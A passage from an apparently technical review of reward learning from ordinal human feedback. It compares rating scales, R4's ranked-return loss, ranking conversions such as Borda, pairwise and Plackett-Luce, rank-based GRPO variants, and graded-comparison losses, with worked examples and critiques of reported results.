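White and colleagues write that each class is most probable when the return is in the middle of its range, but this doesn't follow from their formula for the two end classes. In the example, the probability of "very good" is 0.87 at the midpoint of 0.875 but 0.98 at a return of 1. Training therefore moves the returns of clips in the top class towards 1 and those of clips in the bottom class towards 0.

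### Experiments with simulated and human ratings

White and colleagues first replaced the human rater with a program that knew the true reward. It divided the range of possible returns into equal parts and rated each clip by the part its return fell in. They tested two simulated bodies, Walker with 1,000 ratings and Quadruped with 2,000, and ran each setting ten times. On Walker, performance improved with more classes, and five or six classes beat a method that learned from the same number of comparisons. On Quadruped, two or three classes beat the comparison method, but performance fell as the number of classes rose.

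The researchers suspect that the evenly spaced class boundaries caused the decline on Quadruped, but they didn't test other boundaries. Their explanation is plausible because an untrained robot produces mostly poor clips, so equal divisions of the full range would leave the upper classes nearly empty.

One of the researchers then rated clips of a simulated cheetah, using each number of classes from two to eight. Performance was better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. Each setting had only three runs, and the rater knew what the experiment was about.

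The main human study had 20 participants, who each worked on one of three tasks. Everyone spent 30 minutes rating clips of one or two seconds and 30 minutes comparing pairs of them, in random order, with a ten-minute break in between. Participants rated with only two classes, so the study compared "good or bad" with "A or B" and provides no evidence about longer scales.

In the Cheetah and Swimmer tasks, agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. One Cheetah participant's ratings produced a final reward below -10, while the other runs all ended above zero and usually above 20. White and colleagues also plotted the three best participants separately, and there ratings consistently did better, but this is weak evidence because the participants were chosen by their results. The Hopper task, where participants had to teach a backflip, had no true reward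 to measure, so the researchers judged from videos that the best backflip learned from ratings looked more like what they wanted.

Participants gave about 14 ratings per minute but only 8.7 comparisons, so a comparison took roughly 60 per cent longer. For the cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating because the two clips often looked very similar. But each comparison covers two clips, so people judged about 17 clips per minute when comparing and 14 when rating.

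In the questionnaires, participants described comparisons as more demanding and discouraging than ratings, and felt they had done better with ratings. Yet they were evenly split on which they preferred. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

White and colleagues list several weaknesses of their method. Some classes may contain far more clips than others, people may change their standards as they tire, and the reward model gets no information about which of two "good" clips is better. They suggest starting with ratings and switching to comparisons for fine distinctions. A follow-up, *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also uses the ratings to push the policy away from poorly rated behaviour, more strongly for lower classes.

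### R4: rank the returns, then compare with the ratings

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, dispense with class boundaries. Their method, R4 (short for Ranked Return Regression for RL), picks one trajectory at random from each class, predicts the return of each, and ranks the predictions from 0 for the lowest upwards. If the reward model is right, the trajectory from class 0 has rank 0, the one from class 1 has rank 1, and so on. The loss is the mean squared difference between rank and rating:

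$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \left(\hat{\text{rank}}(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\right)^2$$

where $c(\tau_i)$ is the human's rating of trajectory $\tau_i$. For three trajectories with ratings 1, 2 and 0 and predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67$.

Ordinary ranks don't work for gradient-based training, because a slight change in a return usually leaves every rank the same. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change smoothly. With the standard operator and a smoothing strength of 1, as in the experiments, two trajectories with returns of 2.0 and 2.1 get soft ranks of 0.45 and 0.55. Returns of 2 and 3 get exactly 0 and 1, and widening the gap further doesn't change the ranks. The loss thus encourages a gap of at least 1 between neighbouring classes but sets no upper limit.

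R4 can also be used with a scale that changes during training. Raters can add a class below the lowest one when they see a clip worse than anything in it, and they can merge classes of bad clips when they no longer care about the distinctions between them.

#### The midpoint objection

Kharyal and colleagues object that White and colleagues' loss pulls the return of every trajectory in a class towards the middle of the class's range. Suppose a person's true reward function gives every "good" trajectory a return slightly above the middle. A different reward function that put them exactly in the middle would have a lower loss, so training that minimized the loss perfectly would not find the true one.

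This is correct for the inner classes, although the end classes move towards 0 and 1. The ordered logit has the same property, since a single rating of 3 fits best with a quality in the middle of level 3. The harm depends on how freely the reward model can move individual trajectories. A model that rewards single steps can't place every clip at a midpoint if the clips share many steps, and repeated ratings of one clip would pull it away from the middle, as the two 3s and a 4 did. But each clip in these experiments usually gets one rating, so the objection still matters.

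#### What the guarantee covers

Kharyal and colleagues prove that the solutions of their loss are "complete and minimal", meaning that a reward function minimises the loss if and only if it puts every higher-rated trajectory above every lower-rated one. The proof assumes that the person has a fixed reward function, that the reward model can represent it, and that the person assigns trajectories to classes without error. The soft ranks can be approximate; with four classes, the result still holds if each is within about 0.41 of the true rank.

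The guarantee covers only the order of the predicted returns. Returns of 1, 2 and 3 for three classes satisfy it as well as 1, 2 and 300, and both are in R4's set of solutions. The two spacings can lead a reinforcement learning algorithm to different policies, as in the earlier relabelling example. No loss could exclude one of them without a further assumption, as Kharyal and colleagues point out, so in practice the spacing depends on the neural network, the penalty on large rewards and the minimum gap in the soft ranks.

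Real ratings contain errors. The researchers show in an appendix that the loss is then lowest when the soft rank equals the average rating a trajectory would receive. R4 therefore still finds the right order if better trajectories get higher ratings on average, even when many individual ratings are wrong. However, the average depends on the numbers assigned to the levels. If raters split evenly between 0 and 3 on one trajectory and all give another a 1, the first ranks higher with an average of 1.5, but it would rank lower if the top level counted as 1.9 instead of 3. With noisy ratings, R4 therefore relies partly on the equal spacing between levels that ordinal methods are meant to avoid.

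#### Simulated results

In the simplest test, Kharyal and colleagues trained both rating methods on the same fixed set of simulated ratings for three robot tasks, and R4 did better on all three. They report p-values below 0.03 throughout, but their table gives 0.04 for the final return on the Reacher task (a robot arm that must touch a target) and 0.05 for the area under its learning curve. They also corrupted some ratings by moving them up or down one class. In a pole-balancing task, R4 did about as well with 80 per cent of the ratings corrupted as the older method did with 10 per cent.

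In a larger test, the agents received simulated feedback during training. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with the rating method of White and colleagues and with three methods that learn from comparisons, called PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. The final returns were:

| Task | R4 | White and colleagues' method | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 737 | 77 | 627 (QPA) |
| Walker-stand | 594 | 239 | 293 (SURF) |
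| Cheetah-run | 748 | 111 | 502 (QPA) |
| Quadruped-walk | 501 | 438 | 142 (SURF) |
| Quadruped-run | 451 | 467 | 215 (PEBBLE) |
| Humanoid-stand | 537 | 5 | 30 (PEBBLE) |

R4 had no significant advantage over the older rating method on either Quadruped task. Kharyal and colleagues report that it beat every rival significantly on the other four tasks, but their Walker-walk figures don't support this. R4 led QPA there by 109 points, with standard deviations of 173 and 199, and five runs per method can't give the reported p-value of 0.005 with those figures. The test presumably counted several episodes from each run as if they were independent. The researchers also claim that R4 learned significantly faster than all rivals on three tasks, but the areas under the learning curves in their appendix meet their own threshold against all four rivals only on Humanoid-stand.

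White and colleagues had found that ratings worked better than comparisons on Walker, so it is also odd that the older rating method did so badly on Walker-walk, where even PEBBLE reached 246. The two groups used different settings, and the older method is sensitive to the number of classes.

R4 also got some help from its training setup, which collected more feedback early on, used its own method of choosing clips, and started with finer classes that it later merged. On Walker-walk, the simulated rater began with 16 return ranges and ended with 10. The competing methods kept their default settings, but giving them the same feedback schedule and clip selection didn't improve them. Without that schedule and clip selection, R4 did about as well in two of three tasks.

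The budgets were equal in that one rating counted the same as one comparison. A comparison involves two trajectories, so a person supplying the comparisons would have had to watch twice as many. If the timings from White and colleagues carry over, the comparisons would also have taken more time, but those timings were for "good or bad" ratings, and choosing among ten or more levels may well be slower. A rating on such a scale can also convey more information, up to 3.3 bits for ten levels against one bit for a comparison.

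#### The study with eight people

The simulated rater never makes mistakes unless the researchers add them, so Kharyal and colleagues also recruited eight people. Seven rated clips of Reacher and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that had to hop forwards. The raters could choose the number of classes, extend the scale when a worse or better clip appeared, and skip clips they were unsure about. The researchers trained on 100 ratings from each person for each task.

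Participants used between 4 and 12 classes. Some put only one clip in a class, and they often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same true return. R4 achieved a higher average final return with these ratings than the older method, at -28 against -45 on Reacher and 1,410 against 724 on Hopper. Because both methods learned from the same people's ratings, the result is good evidence that R4's loss uses such ratings better, at least in these two tasks. It doesn't show whether ratings are better than comparisons, because the study didn't collect any comparisons.

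Participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The first three did not fill in the workload survey because the researchers introduced it partway through. Seven of the eight participants had a background in computing or AI.

### Mixing categories with numbers

Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, argue that someone who rates a clip not only categorizes it but also senses how far it is from some internal standard. Their reward model learns from two losses at once, the cross-entropy described above and a squared error against a number derived from the rating. Training also adjusts the weight of each loss, favoring the one with the lower estimated uncertainty.

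Wu and colleagues turn a clip's rating into a number by adding it up over every step of the clip, multiplying by 0.5, adding 1 and taking the logarithm. For a clip of 50 steps, the classes 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3. The gap between classes 0 and 1 is therefore about five times the gap between classes 1 and 2. They chose the logarithm to keep training stable, and nothing in the ratings supports this spacing.

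They also criticise cross-entropy for ignoring order, because it penalises every wrong class alike. This criticism applies to a classifier with a separate output for each class, but not to the formula from White and colleagues, which calculates all the probabilities from a single return. In the worked example, the loss was 1.8 if the person chose "bad" and 7.0 if they chose "very bad".

Wu and colleagues report that the combined method consistently beat the original in six simulated tasks with two to six classes. With a suitable number of classes, it even beat an agent that learned from the true reward. A program generated all the ratings. Someone training a robot for a new task would also not know in advance how many classes would be suitable.

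### Predicting a distribution over levels

For language models, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces a reward model that predicts how likely an answer is to deserve each level from 1 to 9. It takes a language model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as its next output and rescales them to add up to 1. If raters disagree about an answer, the distribution can have two peaks, whereas a single reward would fall between them.

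Despite the rating-like scale, the training data are comparisons. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is the chance that a level drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_A(s) \sum_{t < s} p_B(t)$$

For example, suppose answer A has a 0.2 chance of scoring 5 and a 0.8 chance of scoring 7, while answer B is equally likely to score 4 or 7. A scores higher in half of all draws, B in a tenth, and they tie in the rest. Training raises the chance that the preferred answer scores higher, which pushes preferred answers towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1.

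A model trained only on comparisons can't learn that a 7 means a good answer. So the researchers labelled answers as good, normal or bad, and trained the model to score good answers 7 to 9, normal ones 4 to 6 and bad ones 1 to 3. On a common benchmark for reward models, this cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Accuracy rose on tests with checkable answers but fell on some others. The researchers attribute the drops to rough labels, which came mostly from an AI system.

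Replacing the researchers' loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. They turn the distribution into a reward by taking the average level. Taking the most likely level instead lowered accuracy by 9 to 17 points because it produced so many ties.

Taking the average also brings back the assumption that the levels are equally spaced. Relabelling level 9 as 20 would leave every probability in the training formula unchanged, because the formula uses only the order of the levels. But it would change the average, and with it the answers a chatbot learns to give.

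### Learning without assigning numbers

All these methods use ordered categories to find a numerical reward, but a smaller body of work changes the reinforcement learning algorithm so that it needs only the order. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* starts from cases such as levels of risk, where a designer can rank the outcomes but has no sensible numbers for them. As *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019) notes, an algorithm can't simply add up such rewards, so it needs another way to judge a policy.

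Weng, in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, discusses two ways to compare policies using only the order of the scores. One compares outcomes with a reference point, and the other uses quantiles. Suppose again that policy A always scores 5, while policy B scores 1 or 10 with equal probability. If the goal is to beat a 4, A is better because it always succeeds, while B succeeds half the time. If the goal is to beat a 6, B is better because it still succeeds half the time, while A never does. A quantile rule might compare the highest score that each policy reaches at least 90 per cent of the time, which is 5 for A and 1 for B. Relabelling the 10 as an 8 changes none of these results. The designer still has to choose the reference point or the quantile, but it is easier to discuss how often a policy does worse than a 4 than whether a 10 is worth twice as much as a 5.

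Zap and colleagues adapted Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future return of each action. For each action, their version estimates a count of how often each level will occur afterward, giving later occurrences less weight. Suppose there are three levels, an action has just earned level 3, and the counts for the next state are 0, 2 and 1. Multiplying these counts by a discount factor of 0.9 and adding 1 for level 3 gives a new target of 0, 1.8 and 1.9.

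The algorithm then divides the counts by their total to get probabilities, and works out how likely each action is to earn a higher level than another. Ties count as half. If action A has probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the three levels, and action B has 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, then A's chance of winning is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.45 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.49$$

so the agent prefers B, although the two have the same average level. With more than two actions, each action's value is its average chance of beating the others, which Joppen and Fürnkranz call the Borda score, after a voting rule.

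This removes the problem of where to put zero. In the earlier charging example, the algorithm divides by the total, so the number of steps no longer affects the result, and docking is preferred because 10 ranks above 2. But in some tasks the number of steps should matter. If a robot earns the same level for every second it stays upright, the algorithm can't distinguish falling after one second from falling after a hundred unless the designer adds a lower level for the fall.

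Zap and colleagues found that their algorithms performed about as well as the numerical versions on several standard tasks, with early evidence of an advantage when the reward is simple and untuned. They made the ordinal rewards by replacing each task's numerical rewards with their ranks, so no human raters took part.

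## Ranking several items and converting the order into rewards

With the ordinal methods above, people still have to choose a level on a scale. Ranking needs no scale, so nobody has to decide what counts as a 4. Suppose a lenient person would rate four answers about the wine stain, A to D, as 9, 8, 7 and 5, and a harsh person would rate them 6, 4, 3 and 1. Both would rank them A, B, C, D. Differences in harshness and uneven gaps between levels don't affect a ranking, because neither changes the order.

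AI judges have similar trouble with scales. *RankBuffer* (2026), a method for training language models, is based on the observation that a judge's scores for separate answers often bunch together and can vary from one prompt to the next.

Developers have three main ways to turn the order A, B, C, D into rewards.

### Position as the reward

The simplest conversion gives each answer one point for every answer ranked below it, so A, B, C and D, ranked from best to worst, get 3, 2, 1 and 0. This is the Borda count, the voting rule behind the Borda score in the last section. If several people rank the same answers, the developer adds up their points. If someone can't choose between B and C, each gets 1.5, one point for beating D and half a point for the tie.

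Lists of different lengths need rescaling, because the best of nine answers would otherwise get 8 points and the best of four only 3. RankBuffer's formula puts every list on a scale from -1 to 1:

$$r = -1 + \frac{2q}{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of answers and $q$ is how many of them rank lower. The four answers now get 1, 0.33, -0.33 and -1. This equalises the ends of the lists but not the steps. One place is worth 0.67 in a list of four and 0.25 in a list of nine, so a rater who swaps two neighbours does more damage in the short list.

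An answer's points also depend on what else is in the list. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B, C, D and two rank them B, C, D, A. A gets 9 points and B gets 12. If the developer removes C and D, A wins by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

### Splitting the list into pairs

The second method breaks the ranking into every pairwise comparison it implies. A list of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give six pairs (A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D) and nine answers give 36. The developer then fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the pairs. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes summing the pair losses as a straightforward way to model a ranking.

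If a reward model scores the four answers 2, 1, 0 and -1, the scores differ by 1 in three of the pairs, by 2 in two, and by 3 in one. The loss for each pair is 0.31 when the difference is 1, 0.13 when it is 2, and 0.05 when it is 3, so the six losses total about 1.24. Developers usually divide the total by the number of pairs, because otherwise a list of nine answers would count six times as much as a list of four.

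OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, whose labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. It kept all the pairs from one list in the same training batch because the pairs share answers. Each answer in a list of nine appears in eight pairs. If a developer shuffles the pairs into a larger dataset, a single pass updates the model on every answer eight separate times, and the model starts to memorise answers instead of learning what makes them good. Keeping the list together also saves computation, because the model can score each of the nine answers once and reuse the scores in all 36 pairs.

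Because the pairs overlap, six pairs from one ranking are weaker evidence than six separate comparisons. If a rater puts A last by mistake, three of the six pairs are wrong.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The third method gives a probability to the ranking as a whole. It takes its name from Plackett and Luce, and it treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

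$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_{(j)}}}$$

where $r_{(k)}$ is the reward of the answer in place $k$. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With the rewards of 2, 1, 0 and -1 from before, the calculation for A, B, C, D is:

| Choice | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A from all four | 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1 + 0.37) | 0.64 |
| B from B, C and D | 2.72 / (2.72 + 1 + 0.37) | 0.67 |
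| C from C and D | 1 / (1 + 0.37) | 0.73 |
| D from D alone | 0.37 / 0.37 | 1 |

The product, 0.31, is the model's probability for this exact order, so the loss is -ln 0.31, or 1.16. These rewards, like Bradley-Terry rewards, have an arbitrary zero point, as *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes.

Multiplying the six pair probabilities gives a slightly different figure, 0.29. The gap is easier to see when all four answers have the same reward. Plackett-Luce then gives each of the 24 possible orders a probability of 1/24, while the pair method treats the six comparisons as independent coin tosses and gives each order 1/64. The remaining probability goes to 40 combinations that no ranking can produce, such as those with A over B, B over C and C over A.

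Plackett-Luce can mispredict people's choices when a list contains near-duplicates, which are common when one chatbot writes all the answers. Suppose one answer recommends soda water and two recommend salt in slightly different words. If people are evenly split between soda water and salt, the soda answer ranks first in half of the rankings. But if all three answers have equal rewards, Plackett-Luce predicts that the soda answer will rank first in only a third. To predict half, it has to give the soda answer a higher reward, and then it wrongly predicts that two thirds of people would choose soda over either salt answer in a direct comparison.

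### Fitting whole rankings or pairs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out which method learns more from the same rankings. They assume that an answer's true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. Both methods then converge on the right weights if the lists contain answers that differ in the relevant features. Their error shrinks with the square root of the number of rankings, so halving the error takes four times as many rankings.

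With enough data, fitting the whole ranking is more precise, because it uses the true probability of the ranking while the pair method double-counts overlapping evidence. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings. Fitting the whole ranking gave a smaller error for lists of four, and the gap was larger for lists of nine. However, their guarantee for limited data is better for the pair method, since the bound for whole rankings contains an extra factor of $K^2$. They think this factor comes from a loose proof, not a real disadvantage.

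The same paper proves that an accurate fit doesn't always lead to a good policy. In an example with four actions, a policy that picks the action with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from. An action that rarely appears in the data can get a high fitted reward by chance. A pessimistic version, which lowers the rewards of such actions, gets steadily closer to the best policy as the data grow.

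The theoretical advantage of whole rankings holds only if people rank as Plackett-Luce assumes, and later results are mixed. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) cites work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which longer rankings improved learning in theory, but splitting them into pairs was faster and did better in experiments. Katkuri and colleagues also tested both approaches on three simulated robot-arm tasks. An AI model ranked three, four or five images by how close the robot was to finishing, and the researchers trained reward models on either the whole rankings or the pairs within them. One of these two methods had the highest success rate in two of the three tasks, ahead of methods that asked for one pair at a time. The researchers emphasise that at least one list length worked well in every task, but they tried Plackett-Luce at three list lengths, which gave it more chances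 of a good result than the single-pair methods had.

### Ranks in language-model training

All the methods so far need a person or a model to rank a list. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training language models, already produces suitable lists because the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO standardises the rewards within each group and uses the results as advantages. As *GRRM* (2026) points out, GRPO reinforces an answer only if it beats the group average, so a judge that puts two answers in the wrong order pushes training in the wrong direction.

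In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) rank answers by a reward model's scores, not by human judgments, and keep only the order. They argue that a reward model trained on comparisons has learned which answer is better, but is much less reliable about how much better. The best answer in a group gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets -2, and the others are evenly spaced between them.

Choi and colleagues trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using eight answers per prompt, and had GPT-5 compare the results with those of ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps. For the largest model, GOPO won between 52 and 61 per cent of comparisons on a summarisation task and between 46 and 59 per cent on a chat task. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. They write that GOPO is guaranteed to tie or win whenever training stops, but their results include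 win rates of 46 and 47 per cent.

Part of the speed-up may come from larger updates rather than from the use of ranks. Advantages between 2 and -2 are larger in magnitude, on average, than standardised ones. By the paper's formula, with groups of eight, they increase the squared size of the random part of each update by a factor of 1.7, and the researchers link larger updates to faster convergence.

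Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, use whole-number rewards instead. Their judge, a language model trained on about 40,000 human preferences, reads two answers and picks the better one. In one version, an answer's reward is the number of other answers in its group that it beats, as in a Borda count. In the other, it is the number of fixed reference answers, called anchors, that it beats. The judge sometimes picks A over B, B over C and C over A, so the researchers can also repeat each comparison and look for the order that conflicts with the fewest results.

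They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on two chat benchmarks:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score from an ordinary reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 |
| Judge's probability that the answer beats one reference | 35.8 | 7.8 |
| Number of group members beaten | 38.7 | 9.0 |
| Number of anchors beaten | 39.4 | 11.0 |

With eight votes per comparison, the anchor version rose to 41.3 and 11.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that rankings make better rewards than probabilities, but some of the gain may come from consulting the judge more often. For a group of eight answers, the probability method takes eight judgements because it compares each answer with a single reference, while comparing every pair takes 28. The researchers also present anchors as a way to save comparisons, but comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64.

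RankBuffer is designed to reduce the amount of text the judge has to process. For each prompt, it keeps an ordered list of earlier answers, starting with four. A judge places each new answer in that list, and ranks new answers against each other only if they land in the same gap. The reward is the answer's position in its group, on the scale from -1 to 1. Averaged over four benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 57.3, almost 4 points more than one trained with the best method that scored answers separately. RankBuffer nearly matched Wang and colleagues' group version, with less than half as much text for the judge to process.

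RankBuffer also tested leaving ties in place, and the score fell from 57.3 to 54.3 when it skipped the second step and gave answers in the same gap their average rank. The same AI judge supplied the training rewards and scored all four benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of these gains a human reader would notice.

### What positions leave out

Suppose four answers are worth 10, 9, 1 and 0, and four others are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1. Ranking gives both lists the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0. This matters when an algorithm has to choose between always giving the second-best answer and tossing a coin between the best and the worst. In the first list, the second-best answer is worth 9 and the coin toss is worth 5 on average. In the second list, they are worth 3 and 5.5. Under the ranking rewards, they are worth 2 and 1.5 in both lists, so an algorithm that maximises those rewards always gives the second-best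 answer, even in the second list, where the coin toss is better on average.

The same loss occurs inside GRPO. These are the advantages of the four answers, from best to worst:

| Method | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answers worth 10, 9, 1, 0 | 1.10 | 0.88 | -0.88 | -1.10 |
| GRPO, answers worth 10, 3, 2, 1 | 1.70 | -0.28 | -0.57 | -0.85 |
| GOPO, either list | 2.00 | 0.67 | -0.67 | -2.00 |

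In the second list, GRPO makes the answer worth 3 less likely, while GOPO makes it more likely. Choi and colleagues would reply that nobody knows the true values. If the reward model's score of 10 is an error, using ranks limits its effect.

Rewarding answers by position also gives the best of four terrible answers the top reward. This does little harm for a single prompt, since the chatbot has to answer somehow and should be encouraged to give the least bad answer. It does more harm if a developer trains a reward model to predict positions from many lists, because an answer that tells the user to bleach the jumper might get a 3 in one list while a good answer gets a 0 in another.

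One remedy is to put the same reference answers, called anchors, in every list. Counting how many anchors each answer beats can recover the gaps in quality between answers. With eight anchors, answers worth 10, 9, 1 and 0 might beat eight, seven, one and none of them, while answers worth 10, 3, 2 and 1 might beat eight, two, one and one. Anchors can also show that a whole list is bad, but GRPO removes this information when it subtracts the group's mean. If the best of four bad answers beats one anchor and the others beat none, its advantage is still 1.73. Anchors also become less useful as the model improves, because they can't separate answers that beat all of them. RankBuffer adds better answers to its list as the model improves, and the average list grew from four to about 7.5 during training.

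The other remedy is to learn rewards from many overlapping rankings by fitting a Plackett-Luce or pairwise model. A single ranking doesn't measure the gaps between items, but if B beats C in nearly every list that contains both, while A beats B only slightly more often than not, the fitted gap between B and C is much wider than the gap between A and B. Nobody has to rank every item at once. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani et al., 2024) fits one Plackett-Luce model to a large collection of items using rankings of only a few at a time, and chooses the small lists that will be most informative.

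As with Bradley-Terry, these gaps reflect agreement among raters, not necessarily quality. The lists also have to overlap. People normally rank answers to the same prompt, so no ranking connects an answer about wool with one about tax, and only the reward model's ability to generalise puts them on a common scale. Zhu and colleagues note that their theory would allow lists that mix prompts, but people might find it hard to compare a good stain remedy with a good poem.

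### The effort of ranking

Four answers have 24 possible orders, so ranking them gives at most $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6 bits, while a comparison of two answers gives at most 1 bit. The ranking therefore gives up to 1.15 bits per answer read, and the comparison up to 0.5. Rating the same four answers from 1 to 5 could give up to 9.3 bits, although much of that might reflect the rater's harshness. People reach these limits only if every order or rating is equally likely and they make no mistakes.

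To provide this extra information, the rater has to keep all four answers in mind. Sorting four answers by comparing two at a time can take five comparisons, which means a lot of rereading when the answers are long. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask people about no more than seven options, but some InstructGPT labellers had to rank nine. Katkuri and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of ranking similar items helps explain why most developers ask people to compare pairs. They add that the trade-off is different for AI judges, which can rank several items in one query without getting tired.

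A strict ranking also forces raters to order answers that seem equally good to them. If C and D differ only in a comma, the rater picks an order more or less at random, and the position method gives C a full point more than D, the same lead it gives A over B.

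## Asking which is better and by how much

A graded comparison lets the rater record that one answer is only slightly better than another, which a ranking can't show. With six possible labels, one judgement can convey up to 2.6 bits of information, compared with one bit for just choosing the better answer. But raters may label the same difference differently, one calling it "significantly better" and another "slightly better".

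### Two labelling schemes

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of language models, describes a four-level scale for comparing answers. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different versions of the model, and had to choose one. They then rated their choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons this way.

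Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) uses a whole-number scale from -3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale has no 0, because the researchers wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of declaring a tie. Annotators could also mark both answers as too bad to compare, which partly makes up for the lack of absolute judgements.

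Three to five people labelled each pair. Wang and colleagues took the three labels closest to one another, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. They dropped the 10 per cent of pairs where even those three labels were more than two points apart. They also dropped the 22 per cent whose average rounded to 0, such as a pair with labels of -1, -1 and 1. Agreement between annotators, on a measure where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, as one would expect after removing pairs that people disagreed about.

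The strength labels carry information. *Llama 2* reports that, on new helpfulness comparisons, Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotator on 80.7 per cent of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5 per cent of "better" pairs, 60.9 per cent of "slightly better" pairs and 54.7 per cent of "negligibly better" pairs. The last figure is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Annotators also agreed with one another more often when the answers were clearly different.

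Graded comparisons can also separate answers that ratings leave tied. Nvidia's annotators rated both answers from 0 to 4 before comparing them. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5 per cent still had a consistent winner. Overall, though, the comparison labels correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, so the two kinds of feedback mostly overlap. Some of that correlation may come from annotators trying to be consistent with the ratings they had just given.

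### Three ways to put strength into the loss

Lambert writes that developers most often discard the strength of a preference and keep only which response won. If a rater prefers A to B and the reward model already gives A a reward 1.0 higher, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.31 whether the rater called A slightly or significantly better.

Meta's method subtracts a margin $m$ from the difference:

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

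Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four levels, from strongest to weakest, and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With the larger set, if the preferred response's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the loss is $-\ln \sigma(1-1)$, or 0.69, for "slightly better" and $-\ln \sigma(1-3)$, or 2.13, for "significantly better". Training therefore pushes the two rewards further apart when the label is stronger.

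With a margin, the reward gap also no longer gives the odds that a person will choose one answer over the other. In the earlier case, 73 per cent of people prefer A and the best-fitting gap is 1. If everyone also marks their choice as "significantly better", whichever answer they chose, a margin of 3 moves the best-fitting gap to about 3.5.

Wang and colleagues introduced a scaled loss, which multiplies the whole loss by the strength:

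$$L = -m \ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

In their data, $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The losses in the example are 0.31 for the weakest label and 0.94 for the strongest. Multiplying the loss by $m$ is like showing the model a "much better" pair three times, and it doesn't require the rewards to differ by any particular amount.

The scaled loss in effect gives stronger preferences more weight. Suppose two people call A much better and three call B slightly better. Plain Bradley-Terry favours B by 0.41, because B has more votes. The scaled loss gives each "much better" vote a weight of 3 and each "slightly better" vote a weight of 1, so A leads 6 to 3 and is favoured by 0.69. If "much better" counted for less than 1.5 times as much as "slightly better", B would still be favoured.

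The third method uses soft labels. An ordinary comparison counts as a certain win for the chosen answer, while a soft label counts as a win with probability $p$:

$$L = -p \ln \sigma(d) - (1-p) \ln \sigma(-d)$$

where $d$ is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as possible values of $p$ for four levels. The slope of this loss is $\sigma(d) - p$, which is zero when

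$$d = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The best difference is therefore about 1.1 for a label of 0.75 and 2.9 for a label of 0.95. If the reward model scores the two answers further apart than that, training narrows the gap.

Here are the methods side by side for a difference of 1.0. The push is the size of the loss's slope, which shows how strongly one comparison widens the gap.

| Method | Loss for "slightly better" | Loss for "significantly better" | Push for "slightly better" | Push for "significantly better" | Best difference |
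|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 | no limit |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | 0.69 | 2.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 | no limit |
| Scaled by 1 and 3 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.81 | no limit |
| Soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.1 and 2.9 |

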